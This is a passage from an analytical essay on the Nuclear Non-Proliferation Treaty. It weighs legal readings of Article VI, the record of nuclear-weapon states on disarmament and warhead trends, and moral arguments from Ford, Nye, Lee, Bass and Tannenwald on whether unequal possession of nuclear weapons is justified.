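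Walker admitted that Article VI, the treaty's only article on disarmament, expressed this promise vaguely, but he called the expectation attached to it "unambiguous". Much of the dispute is about whether the wording or the expectation counts.

### The wording of Article VI

In Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on measures towards nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for "general and complete disarmament" under strict international control. The words "at an early date" apply only to the arms race. General and complete disarmament would cover tanks and warships as well as nuclear weapons, and would leave countries with little more than police forces.

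Christopher Ford, then the American special representative for non-proliferation, traces the negotiations in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). In September 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee asked for a treaty "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps to halt the arms race and cut stockpiles. By including "or followed by", they made a considerable concession, because disarmament could then wait until after the treaty. India and Egypt wanted a tighter link but could not persuade even the other six.

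In 1967 Canada suggested a declaration that the nuclear powers intended to disarm. Mexico wanted an article committing the parties to negotiate in good faith towards a list of specific goals. In their draft of January 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union kept Mexico's phrase about good faith but dropped the list. They warned that insisting on concrete steps could wreck the treaty. Delegations that opposed such steps pointed to the review conferences, where dissatisfied members could raise the matter later.

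### Whether the parties have to reach an agreement

Ford concludes that Article VI obliges states to seek negotiations sincerely, but not to reach an agreement, or even to hold talks if nobody will talk to them. He points out that the drafters wrote Articles I and II as flat prohibitions, so they knew how to require a result when they wanted one. The American negotiator Gerard Smith said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Ford also thinks a duty to conclude negotiations makes no sense for a single country, because it would put the United States in breach if it offered deep cuts and Russia refused to discuss them.

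On this reading, a state that sincerely seeks talks complies with Article VI even while its arms race escalates, and a state that ended an arms race without seeking talks might technically not comply. Ford accepts this odd consequence.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave Article VI a stronger reading. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The court added that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, and that Article VI requires "a precise result". All fourteen judges voted for this duty, but the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, called the passage a dictum, meaning a remark on a question that was not before the court. The opinion was also advisory, so it does not bind states.

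Ford suspects that the court exceeded its powers by interpreting an article it hadn't been asked about. These objections reduce the opinion's authority, but they don't show that the court misread the treaty. His point about unwilling partners is more serious, though the court's reading can still hold if the parties share the duty to conclude negotiations. They would then all have failed in that duty if the negotiations were still unfinished after fifty years, even if nobody could tell which of them was to blame.

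Ford has the better case on the wording, because "pursue" doesn't mean "conclude". Ford's *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011) reports that even Daniel Joyner, a law professor who thinks the nuclear-weapon states are in breach, finds the court's interpretation flawed.

But a duty to seek talks, with no duty to succeed, is compatible with the five nuclear states keeping their arsenals for ever. Defenders who use Ford's reading to rebut the accusation of breach therefore can't also cite Article VI as proof that the inequality will end. They have to rely instead on the expectation Walker described, which rests on political promises made outside the article. The 2000 review conference, for example, agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals. Ford says, probably rightly, that these steps are statements of good policy and create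 no legal duty, but states can still break the political promises they contain.

Even the narrow reading requires good faith. Scott Sagan, in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests judging good faith by what states agreed at earlier review conferences and by "the justified expectations of the other party". The record is poor by that test. Negotiators finished the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, as NPT members had asked the year before, but it has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, another goal from 1995, have never properly begun.

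All five also boycotted the 2017 negotiations on the ban treaty. NTI's *Are States Boycotting the Nuclear Weapon Ban Negotiations Violating Their NPT Commitments?* (2017) raised the legal question in its title. The five could answer that Article VI concerns "effective measures", and that a ban without any nuclear-armed member would not be effective. That is arguable, but Article VI also requires states to pursue negotiations, and it is hard to describe a boycott as doing so.

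### Whether a breach would release the other members

Joyner's own reading treats the NPT as a contract between the two classes of states. His argument, as reviewers report it, has several steps:

- The superpowers' early drafts dealt only with proliferation, and the non-nuclear states got Articles IV and VI in return for joining. The treaty therefore has three purposes of equal weight: non-proliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament.
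- Cuts count as disarmament only if a government designs them to lead to zero. Other cuts are arms control, so the nuclear-weapon states have not done what they promised.
- The thirteen steps of 2000 help to measure whether they comply.
- Their failure is a "material breach", which allows the non-nuclear-weapon states to suspend the treaty between themselves and the five.

The claim about equal purposes matters because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as one that violates a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. If the NPT exists only to stop proliferation, a failure to disarm could be a breach without being a material one. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Joyner (2012) accuses the nuclear powers, led by the United States, of distorting the treaty's balance by putting non-proliferation first.

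Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation to the 2000 conference, rejects most of this in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published in Arms Control Today. He denies that there was any contract of this kind, because non-nuclear states wanted non-proliferation for their own sake. Before the 1995 extension, a West African official told the Americans that his country wasn't then worried about its neighbours' nuclear ambitions but couldn't be sure about them in twenty-five years. For Wulf, disarmament and reactors were "icing on the cake". He adds that nobody can measure intentions the way they can count warheads, and that President Clinton had in any case committed the United States to eliminating its weapons eventually.

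Wulf also argues against treating the thirteen steps as law. One step called for "an appropriate body" to deal with nuclear disarmament. The United States took this to mean a group with no mandate to negotiate, other governments took it to mean something else, and everyone knew about the difference when they agreed to the wording. He argues that governments would stop agreeing to such texts if they thought the texts would bind them.

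The West African official's view fits the security argument for the treaty, and Wulf is convincing about why many states joined. But non-nuclear-weapon states can benefit from one another's promises and still be owed what the five nuclear-weapon states promised them.

Joyner has a respectable case that the five nuclear-weapon states have let the other members down, but the last step, that this frees the others to arm, is much weaker. If Brazil suspended its promise to the United States, it still could not build a bomb without breaking its promise to Argentina, which has kept its own. Article 60 has a separate rule for treaties in which one party's breach radically changes everyone else's position, and its drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. That rule fits the NPT better, but the superpowers and Britain already had nuclear weapons when the other members joined, so merely keeping them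 has hardly changed anyone's position. A large expansion of their arsenals might.

### A promise without a date, a measure, an inspector or a penalty

The two classes made promises of very different strength:

| | Not acquiring nuclear weapons | Pursuing nuclear disarmament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | From the day a state joins | None |
| Measure | No weapons, and a full account of nuclear material | None |
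| Inspector | The IAEA | None |
| Penalty | The IAEA can report a breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions | No procedure, and each of the five has a veto in the Council |

Defenders have a fair explanation for why the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* recounts that people at the time expected progress as the international situation allowed, and nobody in 1968 could have predicted when the Cold War would end. But this doesn't explain why the treaty lacks other obligations for the five nuclear-weapon states. It could have required them to report their warhead numbers every five years without setting a date for eliminating them.

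In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice over disarmament. Six of them had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, and their cases went no further. In October 2016 the court dismissed the case against Britain by the president's casting vote, after the judges split eight to eight. It ruled that the two governments had not had a legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued, so it did not rule on Article VI.

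Outsiders now have less information about nuclear arsenals than they once did. In 2020, the United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's forces under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two governments stopped exchanging public data under the treaty in 2023. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal. This secrecy gives states without nuclear weapons some reason to doubt that the inequality is temporary, even if the nuclear powers still intend to disarm.

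### How far the arsenals have shrunk

The best evidence for the defence is the fall in the number of nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues put the peak at about 70,300 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), counted 12,187 in January 2026, a drop of 83 per cent.

Measuring from the peak makes the treaty's record look better, however. The world had about 38,000 warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970, and the total rose for the next sixteen years as the superpowers continued the arms race they had promised to negotiate an end to. The total has fallen by about two-thirds since 1970. Most of the decline came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Since France and China joined in 1992, France has cut its arsenal by nearly half while China's has more than doubled.

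The total also includes warheads that the armed forces have retired and engineers have yet to take apart. The number available for use has started to rise, as the estimates in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) show:

| | Usable, January 2025 | Usable, January 2026 | Retired, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
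| China | 600 | 620 | 0 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 80 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 490 | 510 | 0 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,442 |

The total number of warheads fell by 54 during 2025, because retired warheads fell by 185 while usable ones rose by 131. At that rate the total would reach zero in about 225 years, but retired warheads will run out long before then. One year's figures need some caution. Russia accounts for 91 of the additional usable warheads, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute its increase partly to new information about weapons it may already have had.

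Governments' plans are more worrying than the change in a single year. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026, and SIPRI reported in June that nothing had replaced it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would respect these limits as long as the United States did, but either government can now exceed them without breaking a treaty. Britain has raised its ceiling to 260 warheads, and France has ordered an increase in its arsenal. China may have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

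Ford is right that the cuts made the world less frightening. The first joint American war plan, from around 1960, called for launching 3,500 weapons if there was enough warning, and officials estimated that it would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. The United States now has about 1,770 deployed warheads.

Smaller arsenals are less dangerous, but the inequality is as great as before. The apartheid charge concerns who may have nuclear weapons, and Britain, with 225 warheads, has the same status under the NPT as Russia, with 5,420. Cuts answer the charge only if they are steps towards zero, since otherwise they show that the five nuclear-weapon states can manage with fewer weapons.

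### Waiting for better conditions

Defenders attribute the slow progress to international conditions. In the NPT's preamble, the parties say they want to ease tension and strengthen trust "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear weapons, and they link elimination to a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Ford infers that tension has to ease first, and that the five nuclear-weapon states need not eliminate their arsenals until everyone agrees to general disarmament. When he returned to government, he based American policy on the preamble's words about tension, as he explains in New Paradigms Forum's *Where Next in Building a Conditions-Focused Disarmament Discourse?*.

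The part of the argument about tension is sensible. No American president will scrap the last warhead while Russia keeps thousands, and the danger from cheats that Nye described would grow as arsenals shrank. The 1990s also support the argument, since the cuts came when relations improved. But Washington and Moscow still kept thousands of warheads when their relations were better than at any time since 1945, so critics may reasonably ask what conditions would be good enough for disarmament.

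The second inference undermines the claim that the inequality is temporary. If nuclear disarmament has to wait until countries give up their armies, the inequality could last indefinitely. Article VI lists nuclear disarmament separately from general disarmament, which suggests that the first need not wait for the second.

The five also cause many of the security problems they say must be resolved before they can disarm. Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and then, in 2019, the treaty banning medium-range missiles, which it accused Russia of violating. Some obstacles are outside the five's control, including the rivalry between India and Pakistan, but these hardly explain why the United States needs 3,700 usable warheads.

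The argument would be more honest if the five nuclear powers said what conditions they need in order to disarm. Carnegie Endowment (2018) called for governments, experts and civil society to discuss this, while granting that the nuclear powers' record gives people reason to question their sincerity. Some critics reject such talks as a diversion because they think the duty to disarm is unconditional. But the critics would benefit most from a list of conditions. If the United States said it could disarm once inspectors were able to verify warheads in storage, other states could work on the inspections and see whether it kept its word.

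### Whose duty it is

Ford points out that Article VI binds every member of the treaty. If the United States is in breach because nuclear weapons still exist, he argues, then so are most other members, since they have done nothing to bring about general and complete disarmament. He adds that a duty to negotiate an end to arms races implies a duty to prevent new ones. On that reading, governments that are lenient toward Iran or North Korea neglect Article VI.

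This is a good reply to any government that complains about American warheads while shielding a state that cheats. It also applies to umbrella states such as Germany, which have a duty to pursue disarmament but rely on the weapons it would remove.

This argument works less well against Mexico or Ireland. They have no warheads to cut, so they can only propose negotiations and attend them, and they did both in 2017. When several people share a duty, those who control the outcome usually owe the most. Everyone in a village may have a duty to prevent a flood, but the villager who owns the dam can't excuse himself by pointing out that his neighbours haven't repaired it.

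### What would show that the promise has failed

Many defenders accept that the inequality is justified only while the transition to disarmament is credible. Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues on prudential grounds that, to keep nearly 200 states committed to the present order, the few with nuclear weapons must over time "demonstrate a willingness" to respect the wish for equity and eliminate their weapons. A moral version of the argument would hold that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states lose their claim to a temporary privilege once they no longer intend to give it up.

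The treaty provides no test of whether the nuclear states intend to disarm, so anyone judging their intentions has to look for other signs. Building new weapons systems is weaker evidence against that intention than it seems, because a government that expected to negotiate for thirty years might still replace an unsafe submarine. But the United States now expects its present land-based missiles to stay in service until at least 2050 and is already developing a successor, which suggests that it isn't planning to eliminate its nuclear weapons before then.

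Expanding a nuclear arsenal is harder to excuse than maintaining one, because a state that intends to disarm has little reason to build more weapons it will have to destroy. China can reply that it has far fewer warheads than the United States and that the biggest arsenals should shrink first. That may justify resisting American pressure for three-way talks, but it doesn't explain how building hundreds of missile silos brings disarmament closer.

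Government statements are also evidence about whether the inequality is temporary. *One Year In* quotes the American security strategy of November 2025, which sets the aim of having "the world's most robust, credible, and modern nuclear deterrent". By its last draft, the 2026 review conference had also dropped or weakened the principle that the treaty's 1995 extension did not make the arsenals permanent. That change makes it harder for the nuclear states to claim that they hold their weapons only in trust.

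These signs suggest that the condition is not being met now. Kristensen and colleagues judge that all the nuclear-armed states intend to keep their weapons indefinitely. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, thinks the NPT has become a regime for preserving the status quo. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2025), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, notes rapidly growing concern that the treaty's political bargain is close to collapse.

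Defenders still have one good answer, which is that someone who applied the same tests in 1986, when there were 70,300 warheads, would have given up on disarmament just before the largest cuts in history. Another political upheaval could make today's plans look equally out of date. But this only shows that disarmament remains possible, which isn't enough to justify calling the inequality temporary.

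### Collective withdrawal

In 2009 the political theorist Thomas Doyle asked what non-nuclear-weapon states may morally do if the nuclear powers subvert the NPT. His argument includes the possibility of the non-nuclear states withdrawing together, which would restore some of the leverage that members gave up in 1995.

The worked example of two rivals helps to show which states would have a reason to leave. If its payoffs are yearly, a state that loses 2.5 a year through its exposure to the nuclear powers gets 0.5 a year under the treaty. It would get 1 if it and its rival both armed, and 3 if the nuclear powers disarmed, so the promise of disarmament was its only reason to join. Over sixty years from 1970, membership is worth more to this state than a local arms race only if disarmament comes within 48 years, by 2018.

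A state that loses less than 2 a year gains from the treaty even if disarmament never comes. It has a grievance over the broken promise but no selfish reason to leave, which may be why so many members complain and stay. A threat of collective withdrawal is also hard to believe, because most of the states making it would lose their neighbours' promises if they carried it out.

They could avoid much of that loss by binding themselves to one another first. Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone has its own treaty, which also requires IAEA safeguards, so Mexico and Argentina could reject the NPT's unequal terms and still be bound to each other not to acquire nuclear weapons. This is the most defensible form of collective withdrawal, since it doesn't punish neighbours for the five nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm.

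Collective withdrawal would still be legally difficult. The NPT has no procedure for leaving as a group, so each state would have to give notice separately and name the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw. More than fifty years of slow progress on disarmament would be hard to present as an extraordinary event. The end of New START or a rapid nuclear build-up would be stronger grounds.

The danger is greater in regions that have no such treaty to fall back on. If a hundred states left the NPT in protest, Saudi Arabia and South Korea would have to wonder whether the remaining members would keep their promises. Mexico and its partners could promise not to build a bomb, but they couldn't stop Iran from leaving the NPT in the same month to build one.

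## The argument that preventing catastrophe matters more than fairness

A defender who doubts that the five nuclear-weapon states will ever disarm needs a justification that doesn't rest on Article VI. Christopher Ford, who reads that article narrowly, offers one in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), a short essay on his website. He argues that when a weapon could destroy civilisation, it hardly matters whether states share it out fairly. This argument doesn't depend on consent from non-nuclear-weapon states or progress on disarmament. If it works, it answers the claim that unequal treatment is wrong in itself, which the other defences mostly don't address.

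### Ford's reasoning

Ford starts with older weapons. Byzantine emperors guarded the recipe for Greek fire, a burning liquid that their forces sprayed at enemies, and Viking settlers in North America refused to let the local people have iron swords. Outsiders wanted these weapons, but Ford knows of none who called the monopoly unfair. He regards that complaint as a modern one, and he thinks it strange that even the nuclear powers accept it, at least in public. His case against it runs roughly as follows:

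1. Nuclear weapons could end human civilisation, which no earlier weapon could do. (Ford allows a possible exception for some biological weapons.)
2. When survival is at stake, avoiding catastrophe matters far more than an equal distribution of weapons.
3. Letting more countries have the bomb would make the distribution more equal without making anyone safer from catastrophe.
4. An unequal arrangement that prevents catastrophe is therefore acceptable.
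5. None of this depends on the nuclear powers disarming, so the arrangement stays acceptable even if complete disarmament never comes.

Ford largely takes the third step for granted. Someone who agreed with Waltz that new nuclear states would be cautious might reject it, though Sagan's evidence about accidents supports it. The fourth step holds only if the unequal arrangement keeps preventing catastrophe. Ford's own account of history makes that less certain, since he says that efforts to control the spread of military technology generally fail in the long run. Nuclear weapons have spread, though slowly so far.

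The fifth step matters more now than when Ford wrote it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) notes that optimism about a future with ever fewer nuclear weapons has faded, and that the United States expects to face two major nuclear rivals by the 2030s.

### Whether a weapon can be both decisive and useless

Ford also accuses the critics of contradicting themselves. Many of them say it is unfair that only a few states have such powerful weapons, but many also say the weapons have no real use in the modern world, so their owners could safely scrap them. Ford answers that states without the weapons have lost little if the weapons are useless, and that the owners have a serious reason to keep them if they are strategically decisive.

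Anyone who makes both claims without qualification is in trouble, but a more careful version survives. Nuclear weapons may be useful mainly because other countries have them. When the front rows stand up at a concert, they see better than everyone behind them, yet they would see just as well if the whole audience sat down. China and the United States may each need nuclear weapons to deter the other's, and neither would need them for that purpose if nobody had any. (A country that fears a stronger conventional army would still lose something.)

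Defenders of the treaty can contradict themselves. Suppose a British minister tells Brazil that nuclear weapons would add nothing to its security, then tells Parliament that Britain cannot do without them. To be consistent, he has to show that Britain's situation is different, and the need to prevent catastrophe doesn't show that.

### Outweighing a complaint and dismissing it

Ford calls the fairness of the distribution "essentially irrelevant" and says that avoiding catastrophe "entirely trumps" the complaint, but he doesn't separate these two claims. The second is much easier to defend, and it doesn't establish the first, because a complaint can be outweighed and still matter. For example, a driver who swerves across a garden to avoid a child does the right thing but still owes the owner for the damage.

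The NPT looks like a standard example of a conflict between the total good and fairness. It probably makes the world safer, but it gives five states a privilege that they did nothing admirable to earn. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill judge a policy by the total good it does, so they can accept one that distributes its benefits unevenly. Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, among others, held that people have claims of right or justice that a greater total good does not by itself override.

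Few people who take justice seriously would risk a nuclear war to make the distribution of bombs more equal, so most of them can accept Ford's conclusion for as long as the danger lasts. They disagree with him about what the five nuclear-weapon states owe the treaty's other members. If the complaint of unfairness is irrelevant, the five owe nothing for their privilege, but if the danger only outweighs the complaint, they still owe the others something and also have a duty to look for a safe arrangement that treats everyone alike.

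### Nye's conditions

Joseph Nye's defence of unequal possession is of this second kind. In his 2005 column for the Taipei Times, he assumed that a moral judgment must be impartial and consider consequences, then listed the conditions for accepting inequality, such as keeping the weapons only for self-defence. Lee (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement*, connects Nye's reasoning with that of Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

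Under Rawls's test, a government would choose the treaty's rules before learning whether it will govern the United States or Uruguay. It would probably prefer five nuclear powers to fifty, but it would also want some protection in case it turned out to govern Uruguay. Nye's conditions provide that protection, while Ford's argument offers Uruguay only a lower chance of nuclear war.

Lee considers a simpler argument, that states agreed to the inequality when they signed. He replies that they may have agreed to a strict interpretation of the treaty but not a loose one. A government that expected disarmament, for instance, hasn't consented to permanent inequality.

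Nye set out five maxims for nuclear powers in his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics* and restates them in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye 2023). A nuclear power should treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and reduce its reliance on nuclear weapons over time. The last maxim does not require abolition, which Nye considers a worthy long-term goal but not a realistic one soon. In the 2005 column he likewise denied that Article VI could require prompt disarmament unless disarming would make the world more stable.

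Nye also argued that if only Iranians bore the danger of an Iranian bomb, the choice might be Iran's alone, but an accident or a regional arms race would harm people elsewhere, who are entitled to refuse that risk. This is a good reason to oppose new nuclear states, but it also applies to the existing ones, because Mexicans never agreed to live with the risk of a war between Washington and Moscow. Nye partly accepted this, saying that non-proliferation also places obligations on the nuclear powers, including avoiding new programmes that suggest they might use their weapons.

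Ford's and Nye's versions of the argument differ when a nuclear power behaves badly. Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine broke Nye's conditions, but on Ford's argument they matter only if they make a catastrophe more likely. On Nye's version, Russia can no longer expect other states to accept its nuclear privilege as fair, but its violation does not by itself entitle them to arm, since their weapons would endanger third parties too.

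### Equality through disarmament

States could become equal if they all got nuclear weapons or if they all gave them up. Ford's argument is strong against the first option. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, also rejects what he calls the argument from consistency, which says that if one country may have the bomb, so may the rest. Mao Zedong apparently accepted this argument. Soon after China's first test, his government proposed to help Indonesia get nuclear weapons, arguing that two big countries should not monopolise them.

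Bass replies that one person's wrong does not give everyone else permission to do the same. He also points out that ordinary laws restrict dangerous things, such as flamethrowers in California and Maryland. People may object to such a law if it is arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, but not if it reasonably aims at public safety. He then imagines that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in 1962 after keeping the bomb from some third country for openly racist reasons. The survivors in that country would be angry about the racism but far more relieved to be alive.

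These replies are convincing, although the flamethrower comparison only partly fits the treaty. A licence usually depends on how its holder behaves, but a nuclear-weapon state keeps its status whatever it does. Bass himself thinks much of the case against new nuclear states also implies a duty to disarm the old ones. By his standard, the least bad new nuclear state would arm only in self-defence against an extreme threat, after exhausting the alternatives, and would work to disarm again quickly. He judges that the present distribution of nuclear weapons fails moral scrutiny.

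Ford's essay therefore does little to rebut the demand for disarmament, as he more or less acknowledges. He leaves aside whether disarmament is feasible, concedes that there is a real moral question about whether anyone should have the weapons, and notes that abolitionists argue mainly from danger, with fairness as "just icing". But abolitionists who argue from danger share his first two premises. If preventing catastrophe matters most, the question is which arrangement best prevents it, and Ford compares only two of the possible arrangements.

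Some invented figures show how much this omission matters. The third row adapts a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, which Nye cites.

| Arrangement | Chance of nuclear war each year | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many more nuclear states | 2% | 64% | 87% |
| Today's nuclear states, risk unchanged | 1% | 39% | 63% |
| Today's nuclear states, risk falling by a fifth every year | 1% at first | 5% | 5% |
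| Equal ban that might break down | 0.5% | 22% | 39% |

On these numbers, Ford is right that today's inequality is better than the wider spread of nuclear weapons. But keeping that inequality unchanged is worse than an equal ban, and steadily reducing the risk is better than either. If cheating raised the ban's risk to 3 per cent a year, the ban would become the worst option in the table. Nobody knows the true figures. Nye also warns against treating each year's risk as independent, because leaders learn, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably made war less likely in 1963.

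A defender can still argue that the ban's risk is high, and the danger of secret warheads gives that argument some force. But the defence then depends on a judgment about inspections and cheating, which the size of the catastrophe can't settle. The third row also shows that a defender can accept inequality for now and still demand a great deal from the nuclear powers.

### A state whose own survival is in danger

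Ford weighs humanity's survival against fairness, but a threatened government may be weighing humanity's survival against that of its own country. Lee asks whether a state without nuclear weapons may ever acquire them. Deterrence might save its people, but only by threatening to kill innocent people elsewhere. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that in a supreme emergency the need to prevent disaster clearly outweighs the wrong of such a threat. Lee instead sees a moral dilemma in which either choice involves a serious wrong.

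He thinks other states can usually remove the dilemma by removing the danger. Even an isolated "pariah" state, which might want the bomb against a conventional invasion, would not need one if others credibly guaranteed its security by conventional means, which is generally permissible. This answers a frightened government better than Ford's argument does, because it offers more than an appeal to the common good. But governments that ask a threatened state to forgo nuclear weapons would have to help protect it. The Budapest Memorandum fell well short of that, since it gave Ukraine assurances but committed no one to defend it.

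### Whether unfairness weakens the treaty

Ford assumes that unfairness and danger are separate, and that a government can therefore address the danger while ignoring the unfairness. The most practical objection is that resentment of the inequality makes the treaty less effective, which increases the danger.

Tannenwald made this objection in 2013 in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, quoting Ford's essay as an example of the view she opposed. Ford had suggested that complaints of unfairness might be "a cynical rationalization" for seeking the bomb. Tannenwald answers that governments with no such ambition regularly make the same complaints. She argues that these governments support the NPT but refuse new duties that would strengthen it, because the duties would fall on them and not on the nuclear powers. They resist measures such as stricter inspections, tougher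 rules on withdrawal and international control of nuclear fuel. A Brazilian delegate told one preparatory meeting that members should avoid attempts to "further increase the imbalance".

Some of her examples are stronger than others. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in April 2013 because nobody had held the promised conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Its grievance was about a broken promise, and it did cost the treaty some cooperation. South Korea complained that the United States let Japan reprocess nuclear fuel but not South Korea, which concerns unequal treatment between two allies. Pakistan blocked talks on fissile material and blamed the suppliers' exemption for India, which it called discriminatory. But Pakistan also feared that India would build up a larger stock of bomb material, and it would have feared this even if the rules had been entirely fair.

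Tannenwald admits that security and money explain some of the reluctance, and that the treaty has lasted for decades despite the complaints. But she claims that an unequal rule needs a principled justification to stay legitimate, and that the NPT's justification is that the inequality will end. The end may be distant, she writes, but "it cannot be nonexistent". In his fifth step, Ford asks the members to accept an inequality with no end.

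The German political scientist Harald Müller argues in an essay for the Hiroshima Report that research in several fields, from neuroscience to experimental economics, shows that people care about justice and become angry and aggressive when others deny it to them. In one type of experiment, a player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Many people reject a very small share, although accepting would make them richer. A government might similarly refuse to help enforce a treaty that benefits it if it thinks others are taking advantage.

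Müller's comparison of two disputes is more useful than experiments on laboratory volunteers because it concerns governments. Western countries once disagreed among themselves over export controls and stricter inspections, but they settled the dispute and produced the suppliers' group and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work. The same issues have divided Western and non-aligned countries for much longer, and attempts to make the Additional Protocol compulsory have failed. Müller attributes the difference to a much wider disagreement about justice between Western and non-aligned countries. His explanation is plausible, but non-aligned countries also had less to gain from the controls, since few of them sell nuclear equipment, and this could also explain the difference.

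If it is even partly right, the earlier worked example shows how unfairness could become dangerous. In that example, a state that lost 0.5 through its exposure to the nuclear powers would keep its promise only if inspectors had a better than 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Suppose the Additional Protocol would raise that chance from 45 to 55 per cent. If resentment prevents the Protocol's adoption, the two rivals arm. Ford would have to count this as a harm of inequality by his own reasoning. Nye can do so more easily, because he includes long-term damage to rules and institutions among the consequences of an act.

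Ford disputes the premise in *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, where he answers Müller's argument that American support for disarmament improved the atmosphere at NPT meetings. Ford found no change in other governments' stated positions, let alone their behaviour. He notes that the Non-Aligned Movement had recently endorsed Iran's interpretation of the treaty at a summit in Tehran. But a few years of speeches supporting disarmament are a weak test of the premise, especially when the United States was also planning to modernise its arsenal.

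### Whether disarmament wins cooperation

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, used statistics to test whether large nuclear arsenals provoke other states. If they do, he reasoned, more states should seek the bomb, and fewer should help stop its spread, when the American arsenal is large. According to a draft of the study in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013), Kroenig recorded whether each country without nuclear weapons explored, pursued or acquired them in each year from 1945 to 2000. He compared this with the number of American warheads, which peaked at 31,255 in 1967, and allowed for other influences such as wealth, industry, hostile neighbours and security guarantees.

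He found no relationship between the size of the arsenal and any of the three steps. Countries outside American alliances were less likely to explore the nuclear option when the arsenal was larger, the opposite of what critics would expect, but the effect was small and disappeared under other measures. In 375 votes on 25 Security Council resolutions about proliferation, governments were no less likely to vote in favour when the United States had more warheads. In the published study, which uses data to 2011, he also found that arsenal size made no difference to whether states gave others sensitive nuclear help.

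The results also count against the opposite fear, that cuts to the American arsenal would lead allies to build their own bombs. At the hearing Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, called the arsenal the country's most powerful tool against proliferation because it reassures allies. American protection may well reassure them, but Kroenig found no sign that a larger arsenal reassures them more. Only four allies in his data began pursuing the bomb, and the American arsenal was on average slightly larger when they did than in other years.

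His method is limited because every country faces the same American arsenal in a given year. He can make comparisons only across years, and the arsenal changed slowly while much else was changing too. He tried several alternatives, including yearly changes and the combined arsenals of all five nuclear-weapon states, and got similar results. The evidence from Security Council votes is less persuasive. Diplomats seldom press for a vote they expect to lose, so the data exclude cases in which a government stops a resolution from reaching a vote. The Council's inaction on North Korea between 2003 and 2006, for example, would not appear in the data.

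A larger problem is that warhead numbers may be the wrong measure. In a critique of Kroenig, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a bipartisan congressional commission's 2009 warning that some states might withhold support if the nuclear powers did nothing more to reduce their "reliance on nuclear arms". The warning was an expert judgment, not a finding. But reliance is different from numbers, since a government could halve its arsenal and still announce that it will keep the rest forever.

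In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Jeffrey Knopf (2012) sorts the arguments for and against a link between the two into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He then asks when each argument would hold. Many sceptics say that states arm because of regional rivals, so the great powers' arsenals make no difference. But one of India's regional rivals was China, which is also a great power. Knopf concludes that neither side's reasoning applies everywhere, so some link probably exists, strong in some cases and absent in others.

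In the Belfer Center policy brief *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf calls resentment of unfairness the most powerful reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. Resentful governments may withhold cooperation even when a new nuclear state would harm them. He argues that they look for evidence that the nuclear powers don't mean to keep their weapons indefinitely, such as American ratification of the test ban treaty. He expects the benefit to be modest because many other things affect what governments do.

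Knopf showed that a link must exist somewhere but did not measure its size. Kroenig measured something that non-nuclear governments may not care much about. Their conclusions are compatible. Cutting warheads has probably done little by itself to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while clearer signs of an intention to disarm might win some more help with inspections and enforcement. A better study would track individual governments to determine whether those that complain most about the inequality are slower to accept the Additional Protocol, after accounting for other motives.

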